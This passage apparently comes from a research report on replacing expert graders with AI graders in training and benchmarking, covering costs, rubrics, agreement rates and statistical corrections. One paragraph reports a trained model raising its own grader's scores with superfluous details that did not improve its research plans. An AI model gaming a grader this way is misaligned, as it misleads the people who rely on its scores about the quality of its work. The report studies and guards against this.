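Pan and colleagues trained their model this way on 1,000 office tasks with four attempts each, so one pass produces 4,000 deliverables. Experts would need about 7,300 hours to grade them at GDPval's 109 minutes per review (calculated).

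Even some AI graders are too slow for reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues rejected a grader that opens files with tools and instead used one that receives page images, plus the values and formulas from spreadsheets. Reinforcement learning raised their model's GDPval score from 45.3 to 51.0 percent. A version trained without rubric scores reached 49.5 percent, so the rubric scores added only 1.5 points.

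Rubrics suit training because they give partial credit. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes tasks on which the strongest model met every criterion only 40.4 percent of the time, and five models did so less than 5 percent of the time. If only perfect work earned a reward, nearly all of those five models' attempts would score zero, and training couldn't distinguish an attempt that met most of the criteria from one that met almost none.

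AI grading can be very cheap when the answers are short. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI grader scored each answer against about seven criteria, and the grading for 50 training steps cost roughly $12. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 12 minutes of a person's time.

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans. An AI system extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten grading criteria for each goal. A copy of the original model then graded eight plans per goal. The model in training never saw the criteria. One pass through the 6,872 machine-learning goals would produce about 55,000 plans to grade.

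For the final test, 25 experts compared plans from the original and trained models on 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair and were allotted 45 minutes per judgment, or 225 hours in total. At half that time per plan (22.5 minutes), experts would have needed more than 20,000 hours to grade one training pass (calculated).

The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time. But they found the original model's plans more feasible and clearer to carry out, so training had also made the plans more complicated.

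A model can learn to raise its grader's scores without improving. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, scores from the model's own grader kept rising after about 120 training steps, but those from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge. The researchers noticed superfluous details in the later plans that may have misled the weaker grader, and they kept the version from step 100. They point out that a company training a frontier model would need human experts for this check because it has no stronger model to use.

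### RAND's study of simple and elaborate graders

In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published a direct comparison of ways to set up an AI grader, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-4.1, graded four kinds of work that experts had already scored: school essays, biology answers, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and records of agents trying to order DNA. The study tested five set-ups:

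- **Single rubric:** the model receives the experts' whole rubric and gives one score.
- **Rewritten rubric:** an AI system first expands the rubric with detailed rules and examples.
- **One item at a time:** the model judges each item in a separate request, and software adds up the points.
- **Weighted sub-criteria:** an AI system splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software sets their weights using invented examples.
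- **Automatic tuning:** software rewrites the instructions to reduce errors on invented examples.

The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale. A dash means Dev and colleagues didn't test the combination.

| Set-up | Essays | Biology | Harmful requests | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 43.6 | 13.3 |
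| One item at a time | – | 14.4 | – | 8.6 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | – | 23.5 | – |
| Automatic tuning | 20.2 | 12.2 | 46.9 | 18.8 |
| Nonexpert people | 15.9 | 18.7 | – | – |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every kind of work. Dev and colleagues suggest that longer instructions can add noise, and that automatic tuning fits the quirks of the invented examples rather than real answers. Judging one item at a time did help some smaller models grade the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, perhaps because it handled many criteria at once poorly.

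The "simple" approach in this study still used a rubric written by experts, so the study doesn't support dropping rubrics. Its biology rubrics had at most 22 items, while PaperBench's have hundreds. PaperBench's AI grader scored one submission far too high when it judged the work as a whole.

The cost comparison uses small groups of nonexperts, with three people for each kind of work:

| | 47 essays | 48 biology answers |
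|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 hours, $300 | 4 hours, $240 |
| GPT-4.1, single rubric | 10 seconds, $0.19 | 16 seconds, $0.16 |

GPT-4.1 was thus about 1,500 times cheaper. It was also somewhat more accurate than the nonexperts on the essays. It led on the biology answers too, but that difference could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the AI grader would still be 726 times cheaper on the essays at a crowd-work platform's pay rates, but their figures of $79.90 and $0.19 give a factor of about 420.

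None of this measures expert time saved, because the people were administrative and research assistants, and experts had already scored all the work to provide the standard of comparison. The answers were also short, at five or six minutes each. The advantage is much smaller for long deliverables because the AI grader has far more to read. PaperBench's AI grader, for example, cost about one eighteenth of the assumed price of an expert (calculated).

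### Checklist items and whole deliverables

AI graders agree with people much more often on narrow checklist items than on whole deliverables. In the Continual Learning Exam, the AI grader matched human verdicts on 96.9 percent of 732 items from 60 submissions. Each item states the expected outcome and the evidence to look for, so the grader mostly has to find that evidence and compare it with the expected outcome.

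However, a submission passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, and checklists average 27 items. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the AI grader and people agreed on whole submissions. Their test sample also averaged only 12 items per submission (calculated), so it is weaker evidence about long checklists, where one mistake is more likely to change the result.

If the AI grader made mistakes at random on 3.1 percent of items, a flawless first assignment with about 19 items would pass only 55 percent of the time (calculated). Claude Opus 5 passed 79 percent of its first assignments, so the mistakes can't be spread that evenly. They may be concentrated in a few submissions, or most of them may be wrong passes, which would inflate the scores. A breakdown into wrong passes and wrong failures would show which explanation is right.

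*MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, reports a similar 96.2 percent for its AI grader, but two people agreed on 99.8 percent of the same criteria. The AI grader was therefore wrong on about one criterion in 26, even though people found nearly all the criteria clear-cut.

Scores for whole answers are much less consistent, even among people. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), AI and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent for two human graders. Yet when experts reviewed the AI's grading, they judged 96 percent of it acceptable. Asking people to approve a grade is therefore a weak test, and projects should have them grade independently first.

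### Uses that tolerate errors, and uses that don't

AI graders are most useful for ranking models. A grader that inflates every model's score equally still puts the models in the right order, and the Remote Labor Index's AI grader ranked models well despite its inflated scores.

AI grading is also cheap to repeat, which helps reduce random error. When Pan and colleagues regraded the same deliverables, scores for single tasks typically moved by about three points, but the average over 220 tasks moved by less than one. Repetition doesn't correct consistent mistakes, though. In the Continual Learning Exam, 553 of 556 items got the same verdict three times in a row, so a grader that misreads an item will nearly always misread it again.

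AI graders are least suitable for measuring how much work AI can do, because their errors are often largest for the newest models. The Center for AI Safety tried other reasonable thresholds for its AI grader, and the scores were still roughly 2.5 to 3 times too high. The grader also missed faults that a person would find by opening the files, such as GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render. Repeating the grading would not have helped with either problem.

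Some graders also favour models from their own family, as FrontierFinance found. This can distort even a ranking, because it raises some models' scores and not others'. Using a grader from a different family than the models being graded is an easy precaution.

### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert ones

A project doesn't have to choose between AI and expert grades. It can have an AI grader score everything, have experts grade a random sample, and use the sample to estimate how far off the AI grades are:

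**corrected average = AI average over everything + average of (expert grade − AI grade) in the sample**

Suppose an AI grader gives 1,000 reports an average of 70 points. Experts grade 50 of them at random and average 64, where the AI grader averaged 72 on the same 50. The difference is −8, so the corrected average is 62. (These numbers are invented.)

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called **prediction-powered inference**, in 2023. The correction removes the AI grader's bias on average, however large it is. But the estimated difference varies with which reports are sampled, and this variation can add more uncertainty than the AI grades remove.

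A version from 2024 therefore gives the AI grades a weight, *w*:

**weighted average = expert average in the sample + w × (AI average over everything − AI average in the sample)**

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI grades. The best weight depends on how closely AI and expert grades correlate. With that weight, the share of expert judgments saved is at most the square of the correlation.

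### An illustration with GPT-5.5

The Remote Labor Index's results for GPT-5.5 show how little expert time this can save when an AI grader passes too many projects. The calculation below is only an illustration, because the Center for AI Safety didn't combine the grades this way or publish the verdicts for each project. It assumes the AI grader passed every project that deserved to pass, which is the most favourable case.

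Human graders passed 15 of the 240 projects (6.25 percent) and the AI grader passed 43 (17.9 percent). If the AI grader passed every project that the human graders passed, its 43 passes consist of 15 true passes and 28 false ones. Each grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the variance of the grades is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of passes.

- **Expert grades alone:** 0.0625 × 0.9375 = 0.059
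- **Expert grade minus AI grade:** this is −1 for the 28 false passes and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.117 × 0.883 = 0.103

The number of expert judgments needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance:

| Method (all figures calculated) | Variance | Expert judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 0.059 | 100 |
| Plain correction | 0.103 | 176 |
| Best weighting (*w* = 0.35) | 0.041 | 69 |

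The plain correction needs 76 percent more expert judgments than using expert grades alone, because the number of the 28 false passes that fall in the sample varies more than the number of the 15 true passes that do. The corrected estimate depends on the first number, and the estimate from expert grades alone depends on the second.

The best weight is 15 ÷ 43, the chance that an AI pass is a true pass. It saves about 31 percent of the expert judgments at most, and the real saving would be smaller. If the AI grader had missed just three of the 15 true passes, the limit would fall to 17 percent. The benchmark also has only 240 projects, so a large expert sample already covers much of it. Weighting would let 45 expert-graded projects replace 60, a saving of 25 percent, but it would take 98 to replace 120, a saving of 18 percent. (All these figures are calculated.)

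*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that the method becomes worthwhile when the squared correlation reaches about 0.4. At that point, an expert sample is as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. GPT-5.5's squared correlation is 0.31. FrontierFinance's AI grader had a correlation of about 0.63 when it used a rubric and 0.20 when it didn't. The squares are 0.40 and 0.04, so the method would save a useful amount of expert time with the rubric and almost none without it.

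Narrow criteria allow much larger savings. In *MKA*, human graders marked 65.8 percent of criteria as passed, for a variance of 0.225. The AI grader was wrong on 3.8 percent, so the variance of the difference between its verdicts and the human ones is at most 0.038. Even the plain correction would therefore need about a sixth as many expert verdicts (calculated). The saving in hours would be smaller, because an expert who opens a deliverable to check one criterion has already done part of the work of checking the others.

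### Choosing what the experts grade

Expert time is sometimes better spent on a targeted sample than a random one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human grades for the kinds of work where AI grades are poor predictors of human grades. In the GPT-5.5 illustration, experts would grade more of the work the AI grader passed, since only 15 of its 43 passes are right.

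If the AI grader really caught every true pass, experts could regrade those 43 projects and get the exact score with 82 percent fewer projects to judge than if they graded all 240. They would have to check the assumption, though, by grading some of the 197 rejected projects. Suppose they graded 50 at random and found no passes. With 95 percent confidence, the AI grader would have missed no more than nine, so the true score would be between 6.25 and 10 percent. That takes 93 projects in total, 61 percent fewer than grading everything. (All these figures are calculated.)

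This kind of screening is probably the best use of an AI grader on a benchmark with few passes. The rejected projects still need checking, because a few wrong rejections change a low score a lot.

Projects can't have experts grade a sample once and reuse the results for later models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects scores using the AI grader's rates of true and false passes, but those rates can change with each model. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI grader passed about 3 percent of all projects from the four earlier models. Even if all those passes were false, correcting GPT-5.5's score with that error rate would give at least 15 percent, more than twice the score from human graders (calculated).

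Checking an AI grader also takes expert time. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that time by carefully choosing which sample experts label. It draws 20 random samples, measures how much the grader agrees with other AI models on each, and sends experts the sample where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. This method needed 32.5 percent fewer expert labels than a single random sample to reach the same accuracy.

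In one medical dataset, the method saved up to $1,041.67. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, the saving equals about two hours of work (calculated). That is modest for one check, but it would recur each time a new model or grader needed checking.
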